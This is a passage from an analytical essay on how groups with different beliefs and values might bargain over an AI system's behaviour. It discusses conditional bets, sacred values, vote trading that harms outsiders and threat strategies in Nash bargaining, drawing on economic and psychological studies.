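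A bet can pass the test when combined with a real trade. Suppose A and B agree that whichever group is right about cultivated meat gets its favorite efficient package among those that leave the other group 50 points. A would get 82 points and B 50 if cultivated meat wins, while A would get 50 and B about 86 if it loses. Both groups gain compared with meeting halfway, for any probability *p* between 0 and 1 that cultivated meat wins. The agreement even passes the stricter test in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014), which requires everyone to prefer the deal under each party's beliefs. But most of the gain comes from trading across issues. The agreement fails when compared with the unconditional traded package, because A gains only if *p* is above about 0.63 and B only if it is below 0.16. A reviewer should therefore compare a conditional agreement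 with the best unconditional one as well as with the fallback.

### Whether anyone should stop a willing bet

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading* (2014), the economist Darrell Duffie asks what could justify stopping two investors who want to bet, know that only their beliefs differ, and harm no one else. He also asks how an enforcement agency could tell a bet from a hedge against risk.

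*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* adds a formal objection to the no-betting condition. It sets three conditions for a regulator: accept any trade between people with identical beliefs, accept any combination of unrelated trades of that kind, and accept each of two unrelated trades by itself if their combination is acceptable. Only a policy of allowing every trade meets all three, so a supporter of the no-betting condition has to reject at least one. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that their own earlier definition of the no-betting condition may be too narrow for people who don't assign precise probabilities.

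These are good arguments for leaving investors alone, but Duffie's assumes that the bet harms nobody else. If A and B bet with control of an AI system, the outcome affects how it treats animals, children and people who never joined the negotiation. The loser may also be unable to win anything back. The no-betting condition therefore seems a reasonable default for AI control, even if it would be too strict for a stock market.

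### Pooling evidence before signing

A and B could first try to find out why they disagree. Critch's result assumes that each knows the other's beliefs and has already learned whatever they can from them. Critch considers this unrealistic if A knows that B has seen things A hasn't, and suggests that A might give up some weight in return for B's information.

Even partial agreement can remove the bet. Suppose A and B compare their evidence and move to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The weights will then end at 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and the traded package has the highest weighted total in both cases. But a party with private information can profit from a bet, so it has a reason to withhold that information. An organiser could reduce this incentive by ruling out conditional terms until the parties have shared their evidence.

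Parties who disagree about the facts need to share their evidence, because combining only their conclusions can give the wrong answer. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them for the probability that they drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who drew white will answer 10 percent, since the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10 percent, the average is 10 percent. But both must have drawn white, so the total is two and the true probability is 100 percent.

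Economists call this complementary ignorance. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that geometric averaging, which multiplies people's probabilities instead of adding them, avoids the error in a similar example about a horse race. It also works for the urn if the observer asks about each combination of balls. Two white balls is the only combination that both people consider possible, so it gets all the probability. However, the paper notes that people may disagree for reasons other than different information, and then sharing evidence won't make them agree.

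People with identical beliefs can still agree spuriously if those beliefs are vague. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the probability of an event is between 20 and 80 percent. Under a proposed reform, Ann would gain 30 points if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, while Bob would lose 70 if it happens and gain 30 if it doesn't. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good, because each can point to a probability in that range at which they would expect to gain from the reform. Yet together they would lose 40 points whether or not the event happens.

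Another option is to wait. Pivato, in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, proposes respecting only those shared preferences that stay stable in the long run as people update on new information, and proves that a planner who does so must be a utilitarian. The parties could also settle their factual disputes by betting credits. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a scheme in which AI models stake credits on their forecasts. Each model does best by reporting its honest probability and staking in proportion to how far it expects to beat a benchmark based on the other models. A and B could use such a scheme to agree on one forecast for the AI system to act on. Their weights would stay fixed, and the better forecaster would win credits instead of control. If they both trusted the system's forecasts more than their own, they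 could adopt those instead.

### Limiting what a good forecaster can win

A small difference in forecasting skill can eventually give one party nearly all the weight. Suppose events of some kind happen 60 percent of the time, and A forecasts 60 percent while B forecasts 50. If the events are independent and occur at exactly that rate, equal starting weights become 88 to 12 after 100 observations. After 500, A has more than 99.99 percent. The 2026 paper *Non-Equilibrium Economics* describes a similar process in markets where people trade on their beliefs. It cites work by Bouchaud and Farmer in which successful bold bets make a few traders extremely rich for a time, so that prices reflect the beliefs of the wealthy.

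An AI system built on Critch's recursion could start with weights based on population and end up serving whichever group had the best data, the best analysts or a run of luck, though none of these makes a group's values more deserving. Animals and small children make no forecasts, so their influence would depend on how well their delegates predicted events.

Parties that lose their bets might not keep to the deal. Desai and colleagues simulated each party's expected reward as the agent moved along its route. The party that wanted goal 2 remained optimistic until the agent turned away, and then its expected reward fell sharply. They warn that such a party may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell likewise say the appeal of these contracts depends on whether the parties will honour them after the bets are settled. Making commitments last is a wider problem, but a designer can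 at least reduce the motive for breaking them.

One way is to guarantee each group a minimum score, as in the agreement that always left the loser 50 points. The table compares that agreement with the traded package and the unlimited bet.

| Agreement | Cultivated meat wins (A / B) | It loses (A / B) | Expected by each group's own forecast (A / B) | Expected at even odds (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
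| Traded package | 70 / 80 | 70 / 80 | 70 / 80 | 70 / 80 |
| Unlimited shift of weight | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 90 / 90 | 50 / 50 |
| Shift with a floor of 50 | 82 / 50 | 50 / 86 | 79 / 82 | 66 / 68 |

With the floor, both groups still expect to do better than under the traded package, but neither can lose everything. If the fallback is still worth 50 points when the result comes in, the loser also has nothing to gain by walking away. At even odds, though, both groups would do better with the plain trade, so the floor doesn't make the bet a good one.

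A designer could instead cap the weights, for example at 70 percent for either group. The traded package would then always have the highest weighted total, which removes the bet. Slowing the shift in weights is less effective. If the machine used the square root of each probability, A would still hold more than 99 percent of the weight after the 500 observations. Any of these limits gives up something the parties would have wanted, judging by their own forecasts. To preserve some of it, a designer could let the weights respond only to a short list of events the parties agree on in advance, and require every forecast to stay between, say, 5 and 95 percent, so that no group loses all its influence through one surprise.

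## Values people refuse to trade

The members of A and B may see the issues between them as questions of right and wrong, unlike the negotiators in most logrolling experiments. Psychologists call a dispute a value conflict when the parties think it is about moral or personal values rather than material interests. People bargain differently in value conflicts, and some refuse to bargain at all.

### The same payoffs, presented as values

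Researchers can study the difference by keeping the payoffs the same and changing only the reason for caring about them. Harinck and De Dreu (2004), in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements*, had people negotiate over interests or values, under high or low time pressure. Negotiators with more time were more likely to get stuck early. When interests were at stake, people who had made little effort to find joint gains began to look for them after getting stuck. People negotiating over values did not make this switch and reached lower joint outcomes, especially when they had plenty of time. Giving A and B more time to resolve a deadlock may therefore not be enough.

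*Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?* (Harinck and Druckman, 2017) tested three interventions on 127 pairs of negotiators, in conflicts over either resources or values. Some negotiators affirmed the other person by thinking positively about them beforehand, some focused on a shared identity, and some considered transaction costs, the costs of reaching a deal. Joint outcomes were generally lower in value conflicts, but after affirmation, pairs in value conflicts did better than those in resource conflicts. A shared identity did not help. With only about 16 pairs in each of the eight conditions, the reversal needs a larger test. In a follow-up, *Values and interests* (Harinck and Druckman, 2019), the best joint outcomes came from pairing an implicit form of affirmation with a directive mediator, so the benefit seems to depend on how the mediator behaves.

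Values can make negotiation harder even when they are compatible. *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* (Schuster, Majer and Trötschel, 2020) reports two preregistered experiments, with 176 and 310 people, in which the parties' values were different but not opposed. In both, people negotiating over values were more averse to trade-offs and offered more compromises. In the larger experiment, they also achieved less, individually and jointly. They perceived a clash of values where there was none, and this made them less satisfied with the result, even after the researchers controlled for how good it was. Telling people about the other side's motives and priorities did not clearly help either group more than the other.

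In *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022) then tried to change how people approached a negotiation. Each of the 253 participants played the manager of a travel company and had to agree with another company on four of twelve sites for new hotels. Some participants read that their company believed in sustainable travel, and others read that its customers wanted nightlife. The other company, which the researchers simulated, wanted remote sites, either to protect local customs or because its customers liked seclusion. Half of the participants also read advice to be collaborative, curious and creative. The simulated company accepted only the efficient agreement, and proposed it in the last round if the participant had not.

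| Average result | Values, no advice | Business, no advice | Values, with advice | Business, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 5.47 | 5.22 | 5.32 |
| Belief that both sides can gain (1 to 7) | 5.10 | 6.07 | 5.41 | 5.84 |
| Respect for the other side (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 5.84 | 5.84 | 5.66 |
| Other side's gain per point conceded | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The satisfaction scores cover only the 191 people who reached the efficient agreement, so everyone compared had an equally good result. Without advice, those acting on values were 0.71 standard deviations less satisfied, a fairly large effect. With advice, the gap shrank to 0.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

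The advice did not make people acting on values more willing to trade. They were also no worse at trading than the business group without advice, so that part of the 2020 result did not replicate, but their preference for compromise did. Of the eight sites each person offered over two rounds, an average of 2.68 were ones neither company wanted, compared with 1.71 in the business group, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations.

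These participants were acting out a company's values, and people defending their own values may be more stubborn. Based on these results, groups A and B may settle for 50 points each because meeting halfway feels more principled. If a mediator gets them to 70 and 80, they may like the agreement less than we would expect from its scores.

### Offers that make things worse

Some people refuse to trade certain values at all. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out weighing it against ordinary goods. Offering money for such a value is a taboo trade-off. In the paper's experiments, people responded to these offers by expressing outrage at anyone who would consider them and by trying to reaffirm their own values. The theory also predicts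 that the longer someone considers such an offer, the more outrage they attract, even if they turn it down. A delegate from A who spends a week studying what B would offer for battery cages could therefore lose A's trust without conceding anything.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied this idea in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed the compromises they were asked about. Each person responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal: the compromise alone, with a material incentive, or with a symbolic concession from the other side. The table shows one set of deals for each group.

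| Group | Compromise | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to Israel | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States and the European Union | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
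| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for ten years from Israel | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers counted respondents as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade on the issue, however much it would benefit their people. That was 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and over 80 percent of the refugees. The incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased both among absolutists.

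Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response fell by about three quarters. People did not think these deals were more likely to succeed, so they were probably not responding to a hidden material benefit. In the deals in the table, the other side only renounced its claim to something the deal already denied it.

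But a symbolic concession can require the side making it to give up something it holds sacred, even if it gives up no land. Another deal asked settlers to accept that Israel would recognise the legitimacy of the refugees' right of return. The researchers presented this recognition to settlers as the painful compromise and, in nearly the same words, to refugees as the concession that might soften their opposition.

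The deals were hypothetical, and people who were less angry about a deal might still have refused it. The backlash against material incentives does not seem limited to one conflict, since Atran, writing for the Library of Social Science (2018), reports finding it in research that also covered Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. But most of Pelc's American respondents were open to moral trades, which shows that people outside a violent conflict can be much more willing to consider them. An organiser would have to find out how many members of A and B are absolutists, and which values they refuse to trade.

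### Values with no common scale

To bargain at all, A has to compare animal protection with heritage and local autonomy, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that some values share no scale. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good, which philosophers call a preferential gap. Any method that gives each option a single score assumes that such gaps don't exist, but the paper cites experiments in which people had them.

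A small improvement distinguishes a gap from a tie, because if two options are equally good, improving one slightly should settle the choice. Suppose A's members can say only that animal protection is worth between 40 and 80 of their 100 points, and that local autonomy is worth twice as much to them as heritage. The traded package is then worth between 40 and 80 points to A, and meeting halfway is worth 50, so A can't say which is better. Adding a fifth of local autonomy to the traded package raises the bottom of its range only to 48, so A still can't choose.

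If *w* is A's weight on animal protection and A also gets a share *s* of local autonomy, A's score is

*w* + *s* · ⅔(100 − *w*).

With *s* at 30 percent, A gets at least 52 points for every *w* from 40 to 80, and B gets 65. A and B can still trade, but B has to concede more because of A's uncertainty. If A could not compare the three issues at all, it could accept only packages that gave it at least as much on every issue. Since B wants the opposite on all three, no trade would be possible.

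Having no scale for comparing issues is different from giving one issue absolute priority. If A cared about heritage and local autonomy only to break ties between packages equally good for animals, it would also have no rate for exchanging animals against the other two issues. But B could still get its way on both by conceding on animals, and would end up with 80 points as before. An absolute priority blocks the trade only if B has the opposite absolute priority on the same issue, or if A thinks the exchange is wrong.

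The usual reply is that people trade sacred values all the time without admitting it. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* that nobody spends unlimited sums on saving lives or protecting nature. They also report experiments by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, in which people were more willing to make such trade-offs after thinking of cases where the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. People also found it more acceptable to distribute a genetically engineered wheat when the chance of harm was one in 100,000 than when it was one in ten. Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

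*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to estimate how each public valued 256 possible peace deals. Both publics valued 55 of them above the status quo. The elements common to these deals included access to holy sites for everyone and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people, although both touch on things that many people hold sacred.

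This reply is weaker than it seems. A government that spends only part of its budget on ambulances limits what it does to save lives, but that doesn't mean it would accept money to let someone kill. Having to choose also doesn't give people a stable rate for trading one value against another. The person deciding whether to emigrate will either go or stay, but might have chosen differently a month later. And a deal that looks good to the public as a whole may still outrage those who refuse to trade a particular value at all.

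The objection is a good argument against giving each issue one exact weight and trusting a formula to pinpoint the best agreement. But A and B can still agree without exact weights if each judges the whole package better than the fallback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves want the people affected to negotiate the standards that AI systems follow.

### Whether a principled person may trade

Someone who can compare the options may still think it wrong to bargain over them. Moral trade comes most naturally to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, but Ord argues that others can take part too. Many people accept side constraints, which forbid certain acts even when they would lead to a good result. These people can't agree to break a constraint, but most trades don't require that. In Ord's main example, Victoria, a vegetarian, gives money to the poor, and Paul eats vegetables in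 return. A firm rule against breaking promises may even make someone a more trustworthy trading partner.

Another worry is that trading for good conduct undermines its moral value, since Paul gives up meat to help poor people and not out of concern for animals. Ord replies that societies use the threat of prison to deter murder, and few people think that preventing a murder this way has no value. To virtue ethicists, who care most about character, Ord offers Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, so Paul may come to care about animals by living as if he did. This is speculative, since Paul might equally learn to see vegetarianism as something he does only in exchange for a benefit to others.

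Ord also admits that trade could reward bad behaviour. For instance, people might take up eating meat so that others would pay them to stop. But he expects people to stop offering such payments if the offers clearly did more harm than good.

Ord's examples are easier than the dispute between A and B because neither Victoria nor Paul has to approve anything they think wrong. If A concedes local autonomy, it agrees to an AI system that will help communities do things A may condemn. A could say that it is only accepting a limit on its influence, and that the halfway settlement would also have given B half of what it wanted on local autonomy, but this will not reassure members who believe that signing makes them complicit.

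### Limits, like-for-like trades and intermediaries

An organiser can keep some matters out of the bargain by making them limits that every package must satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a mathematical version, in which some values must stay within a set range while the system maximizes others. Suppose B regards ritual slaughter as a religious duty, and the practice accounts for 5 of A's 70 points on animal protection and 10 of B's 20. If the agreement has to permit it, A's score in the Nash solution falls from 70 to about 65.5, and B's rises from 80 to about 89. Both groups still do much better than 50.

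Too many limits would leave nothing to negotiate, and limits can also conflict. If group A insisted that nobody may ever kill an animal without stunning it, and group B insisted that its members must be free to do so, no agreement could respect both limits. The groups would have to narrow one of them or go without an agreement.

If a matter remains open to bargaining, the parties can exchange one moral concession for another. Ginges and colleagues note that participants in earlier laboratory studies would sometimes give up one sacred value for another, though not for money. B might therefore accept stronger animal protection in return for a guarantee of local self-rule, but take offence at an offer of museum funding. Ord suggests a special currency that people could spend only on moral services, partly to ease discomfort about mixing sacred and ordinary things.

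American voters have already tried something similar. In the 2000 presidential election, websites paired supporters of the Green candidate Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of the Democrat Al Gore in safe ones. Each voted for the other's candidate, so Gore gained a vote where it might matter and Nader's total stayed the same. Thousands of people posted offers. A federal appeals court later found such swaps lawful when people made them honestly and "without money changing hands".

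The parties can also add symbolic concessions. Without losing any points, A could agree to a preamble stating that respect for local custom is a serious moral position. The order in which the parties discuss issues may also matter. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) rejects the conventional advice to leave sacred values until last or to bypass them with material incentives. Ginges and colleagues quote a 2006 interview in which a Hamas spokesman said that Israel should apologise for 1948 and that the right of return could be discussed afterwards.

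A third option is to have an intermediary propose whole packages, as the researchers did with the 256 peace deals. A's delegates would only say whether they preferred a package to the fallback. They would never have to say what they would accept in return for allowing animal suffering, or be seen considering it. But if the intermediary hides a taboo trade in a long document, or calls it routine so that people will accept it, their consent is weak, and members may feel cheated when they find out. The intermediary should therefore publish what each side would give up before anyone ratifies the package, even though some members may then reject it.

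### Telling a limit from a pose

B gains about 9 points if ritual slaughter becomes a limit, so it has a motive to call the practice sacred even if its members care only moderately about it. This is another form of the exaggeration that affects stated weights, but it is harder to check because we would also expect sincere believers to refuse to say what they would accept in exchange.

Tenbrunsel and colleagues studied how people behave when sticking to their principles could leave them worse off. They paired 212 business students to negotiate over logging on land sacred to a Native American tribe. Beforehand, some wrote an essay about their principles and the issue most critical to them, while the others described how they would approach the negotiation. If talks failed, the parties would go to court, and the researchers varied how likely each was to lose.

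When both sides had a good chance in court, 21 percent of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4 percent of the others. When both had a poor chance, the figures were 0 and 8 percent, a difference that could be random. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that some issues are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people refuse to compromise on them only when they have a good alternative to a deal. The sample was small, and the 21 and 4 percent represent about five pairs and one pair.

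A party that cared only about saving trees could also behave this way. The tribe stood to lose all four groves if it lost in court. With a 75 percent chance of losing, it could expect to lose three groves, and with a 25 percent chance, one. A deal that gave up two groves would save a grove in the first situation and sacrifice one in the second, so such a party would accept it only when the court case looked bad. Giving way under pressure therefore shows that a party will give up some trees to save others, but it doesn't show that the party would sell them.

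A better test is to change what a party gets in return. In the survey by Ginges and colleagues, material incentives reduced opposition among people with strong preferences but increased it among absolutists. An organiser could show randomly chosen members of B different versions of a package, some with extra money and some with a symbolic or moral concession. If opposition falls as the money rises, ritual slaughter is probably negotiable. If money increases opposition while moral concessions reduce it, the limit is probably real. The test works only on averages over many members. It should be private, because leaders can fake outrage and the offers may provoke real outrage. It could fail if B's members learned how the organiser would interpret their answers.

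Past conduct is useful evidence too, especially where people kept to the rule to their own disadvantage and had no bargain in view. But people may sincerely refuse a trade without having thought it through. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* describes sacred values as shortcuts that spare people the work of weighing options. A vegetarian, for example, never has to consider the price of a steak. An organiser could ask members to think of exceptions, as Baron and Leshner did, and then to restate the limit to allow for them. Giving each party a small, fixed number of limits would discourage people from faking them, without weighing anything sacred against other goods.

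A will still have some doubt and must decide whether to challenge the claim. If A accepts the limit, it gains 15.5 points over its fallback. Challenging the limit gains A 20 points if B is posing, but nothing if the limit is real and B walks out. A should therefore accept the limit unless it is more than about 78 percent sure that B is posing. A should be more suspicious of a broader claim. If B declared the whole of animal protection sacred, A could get at most 30 points from the other two issues and would do better to keep its fallback of 50.

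## Threats and harm to outsiders

An agreement can suit everyone who signs it and still do more harm than good. It may harm people who had no part in it. A party may also get better terms by threatening to make the others worse off if they refuse.

### The voter left out

Suppose three voters decide by majority on two projects, P and Q, which affect them as follows.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
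|---|---|---|---|---|
| P passes | +4 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Q passes | −2 | +4 | −4 | −2 |
| Both pass | +2 | +2 | −8 | −4 |

If people vote for what they want, each project fails by two votes to one. But voters 1 and 2 can agree to support each other's projects. Both projects then pass, voters 1 and 2 gain 2 points each, and voter 3 loses 8. The result is still efficient, because any change that helped voter 3 would hurt voter 1 or voter 2.

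The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the case for such trades in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Trading can let a project pass when one voter badly wants it and the others mildly oppose it. If voter 3 lost only 1 point on each project, both projects would be worth having. Both would still fail without a trade, but if a trade passed them, the three voters would gain 2 points in total.

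Buchanan and Tullock also thought that vote trading would lead a group to the package that a majority prefers to every alternative, if there is one. Casella and Macé (2020) review the theory in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and explain why this can't be an argument for trading. When people's views on each issue don't depend on how the others are decided, the only package that could beat all the rest is the one they get by voting honestly on each issue, so trading can at best bring them back to it.

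The trade between A and B can also harm a third group. Group C, which sides partly with each of them, gets 50 points if A and B meet halfway but none if they trade. The total across all three groups is 150 points either way, so the 50 points that A and B together gain from trading all come from C.

### When everyone trades

Voter 3 might hope to recover the loss by joining later trades. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that this can make everybody worse off. In their example, each of six proposals passes by two votes to one if nobody trades.

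| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Voters 2 and 3 first trade votes so that X and Y fail. Each gives up a proposal worth 2 points to block one worth −4, so both rise from 2 points to 4, while voter 1 falls from 2 to −4. Voters 1 and 2 then defeat W and Z in the same way, and voters 1 and 3 defeat T and V. In each trade, the two traders gain 2 points each and the third voter loses 6. After all three trades, no proposal passes and everyone has 0 points instead of 2.

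In Riker and Brams's own example, even the first trade lowers the total, from 6 to 4, although they thought that occasional trading probably does some good and that the danger lies in systematic trading. The three voters could reverse the loss by agreeing to undo all the trades, but everyone would have to negotiate at once. This would not help voter 3 in the case of P and Q, where the other two would refuse.

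Whoever drafts the packages can produce a similar result without trading. Casella and Macé describe work by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia in which an agenda setter wants to pass three measures. Each measure gives one voter 3 points and takes 2 points from each of the others. Each would fail on its own, and all three would fail as a single package, which would leave everyone a point worse off. The agenda setter cuts each measure in half and pairs halves of different measures to make three bills. Each bill gives two voters half a point and takes 2 points from the third, so all three bills pass and everyone ends up a point worse off. A developer who decides which settings of an AI system the parties vote on together would have the same power.

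### What committees and parliaments did

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) let students trade votes in committees of five that had two or three issues to settle. A student could offer a vote on one issue for a vote on another, and could turn down a partner after seeing what the trade would do. Nearly all the groups traded. In 76 percent of rounds with two issues and 64 percent of rounds with three, trading stopped at a point where no pair could gain from another swap.

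Only 17 to 26 percent of the trades immediately gave both traders a better result, though this was more than the 1 to 3 percent expected from random trading. In the committees with three issues, trades were at least twice as likely to leave the traders worse off in the final result as better off. The students were apparently collecting votes on the issues they cared about in case they needed them later, without foreseeing what others would do.

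This is good evidence that people find vote trading hard, but weak evidence about whether it lowers welfare. Casella and Palfrey chose payoffs for which honest majority voting already gave the highest total, so no trade could have improved on it. Casella and Macé also report a 2014 experiment on buying votes for money, with a majority of three and a minority of two. An open market let the minority win too often and did worse than plain majority voting, whereas bargaining between the two groups' leaders did better. This is some evidence for preferring agreements between representatives of whole groups to a market in individual votes.

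The clearest evidence of harm outside the laboratory comes from Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. Parliament received almost 720 applications for railway bills in its 1845 and 1846 sessions and sent them to small committees. To prevent corruption, it barred members from judging any line in which they or their constituents had an interest. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, note that members could evade the rule by helping each other. Viscount Pollington, who represented Pontefract, sat on the committee considering a line through Guildford. Ross Mangles, who represented Guildford and had several thousand pounds in that line, sat on the committee considering one through Pontefract, and both lines won approval.

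Nobody knows whether these two men struck a deal. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage compared lines that members could have traded over with lines that they couldn't. They estimate that trading accounted for nearly a quarter of the approved bills. In their preferred model, the market valued companies that could have benefited from trading about 16 percent below the others, though a simple comparison without controls found no significant gap. They put investors' total losses at between a third of 1 percent and 1 percent of Britain's GDP. Some of that money went to contractors and landowners, so it wasn't all a loss to society, but the figure leaves out the lasting cost of a badly planned network.

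Studies of the United States Congress provide more evidence about who trades votes than about who is harmed by the trades. Cohen and Malloy (2014), in *Friends in High Places*, found that senators used school ties to trade votes, and that these ties affected voting almost 60 percent as much as home-state considerations did. Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023), in *Logrolling in Congress*, studied the House of Representatives from 2005 to 2015. Members followed their former schoolmates most closely on bills that mattered little to their own agendas, as we would expect if they were doing favours. Giving or receiving favours didn't make members more effective at passing laws, but members who did either were more likely to win promotion.

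### Vetoes and minimum scores

If every deal needed unanimous consent, voter 3 could block P and Q. Voter 3 could also block them in the version where voter 3 loses only 1 point from each and the group as a whole gains. Voters 1 and 2 would then have to offer compensation, and voter 3 could hold out for most of their gains.

In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, a reply to a Riker and Brams paper with the same main title, Uslaner and Davis (1975) found that trading in pairs can also go wrong when every voter must agree. In the six-proposal example, a single veto now blocks each proposal, so everyone gets 0 points. If voters 2 and 3 withdrew their vetoes on X and Y, the total would rise by 2 points, but each of them would lose 2, while voter 1, who had conceded nothing, would gain 6. No pair has a reason to make the first trade. All six proposals would pass if put to a single vote, because the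 package gives everyone 2 points.

When people vote honestly on separate issues and their payoffs are symmetrical, simple majority rule gives the best expected result. *Logrolling affects the relative performance of majority and unanimity rule* reports simulations in which vote trading makes unanimity rule perform better once there are enough proposals, because unanimity stops the trades that hurt outsiders. In the paper's laboratory experiment, people were less likely to make deals that were complicated or that did outsiders great harm. Complexity may not limit AI delegates in the same way, since a program can examine far more combinations than a committee can.

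Requiring unanimity leads to deadlock, as happened in Ali's games with language models. A welfare floor, which requires A and B to leave C at least a certain score, is less drastic. The table shows the Nash solution for A and B under such a floor, when each has a fallback of 50.

| Minimum for C | A | B | C | Combined gain of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 65 | 66.5 | 20 | 31.5 |
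| 40 | 56 | 57 | 40 | 13 |
| 50 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 3 |

With a floor of 50, C can't end up worse off than by meeting halfway, but almost no gain remains for A and B. A floor of 20 or 40 gives A and B more reason to make a deal but lets C lose more. Unlike a veto, a floor doesn't let C hold out for a larger share. The floor has to apply to the combined effect of all the deals the parties make, because ten agreements that each take a tolerable 5 points from C would together take everything C had. It also protects only those whose scores someone is tracking.

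Casella and Macé find more reliable gains from rules that let people shift their own votes between issues instead of trading votes with others. Under quadratic voting with 100 credits each, if everyone voted honestly, voter 1 would cast 8.9 votes for P, while voters 2 and 3 would cast 4.5 and 7.1 against it. P would fail, as would Q. But the rule is vulnerable to collusion. If voters 1 and 2 agree not to oppose each other's favourite projects, each can cast 10 votes for their own. Voter 3, who casts 7.1 votes against each project, then loses on both.

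### How B gains from a threat

If the three voters could pay each other, voter 3 could offer voters 1 and 2 the equivalent of 3 points each to drop their projects. Everyone would prefer this to letting both pass, and the total would return to zero. But voter 3 would have paid 6 points just to avoid being harmed, and others might start proposing harmful projects to collect such payments.

So far, A and B have each had a fallback of 50 points. Suppose B can commit itself to an action, such as sabotaging the system for everyone, that would leave A with 20 points and B with 40 if talks fail. Carrying out the threat would make B lose 10 points and A lose 30. The table shows how the threat affects the agreement under three of the bargaining rules.

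| Rule | Fallback of 50 / 50 (A / B) | Fallback of 20 / 40 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 72.9 / 72.9 | 62.2 / 82.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 72.1 / 74.7 | 69.0 / 80.3 |
| Nash | 70 / 80 | 70 / 80 |

Under equal gains, the threat raises B's score by more than 9 points and lowers A's by almost 11, although B never carries it out. The Nash solution stays at (70, 80) because that point is a corner of the set of possible agreements. Below 70, A would lose 7 points for every 2 that B gained, and this threat is too weak to justify that trade. With a stronger threat, one that held A to 0 while B kept 65, the Nash solution would move to about 61 for A and 82.5 for B.

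The greater danger is that A refuses and B carries out the threat. If the chance of this is 10 percent, B still expects 78 points under the equal-gains rule, 5 more than without the threat. A expects only 58, and the expected total falls from about 146 to 136.

In 1953 John Nash extended his theory to cover such moves. In this variable-threat model, each side first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine the fallback. The sides then make their demands, and if the demands are incompatible, both carry out their threats. Each side therefore chooses its threat by working out how the fallback will affect the agreement.

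The logic is easiest to see if the parties can pass points to each other one for one. Let *M* be the highest total they can reach, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ their fallbacks. The Nash solution then gives A

½(*M* + *a*₀ − *b*₀)

and gives B the rest. A therefore wants the difference *a*₀ − *b*₀ to be as large as possible, and B wants it to be as small as possible. Neither gains from a high fallback as such. B will give up 10 points of its own fallback to take 30 from A's, because the difference then moves 20 points in B's favour and the agreement moves 10. Since the two sides have exactly opposite interests at this stage, there is always a pair of threats that neither can improve on, if we allow them to choose at random.

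With *M* at 150, B's threat moves the agreement from 75 points each to 65 for A and 85 for B. If A answers with a matching threat, which would take 10 points from A and 30 from B, the agreement returns to 75 each. But each side would now get 10 points instead of 50 if the talks failed, so a misunderstanding that ended them would do far more harm than before.

Nash's model assumes that the parties are committed to carrying out their threats. Once talks have failed, B would get 40 points by carrying out its threat and 50 by not doing so, so A could ignore the threat if B were free to change its mind. People often are free to do so, but an AI system that executes instructions automatically might not be, in which case B could make threats that nobody would believe from a human negotiator.

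### Threats between whole systems of value

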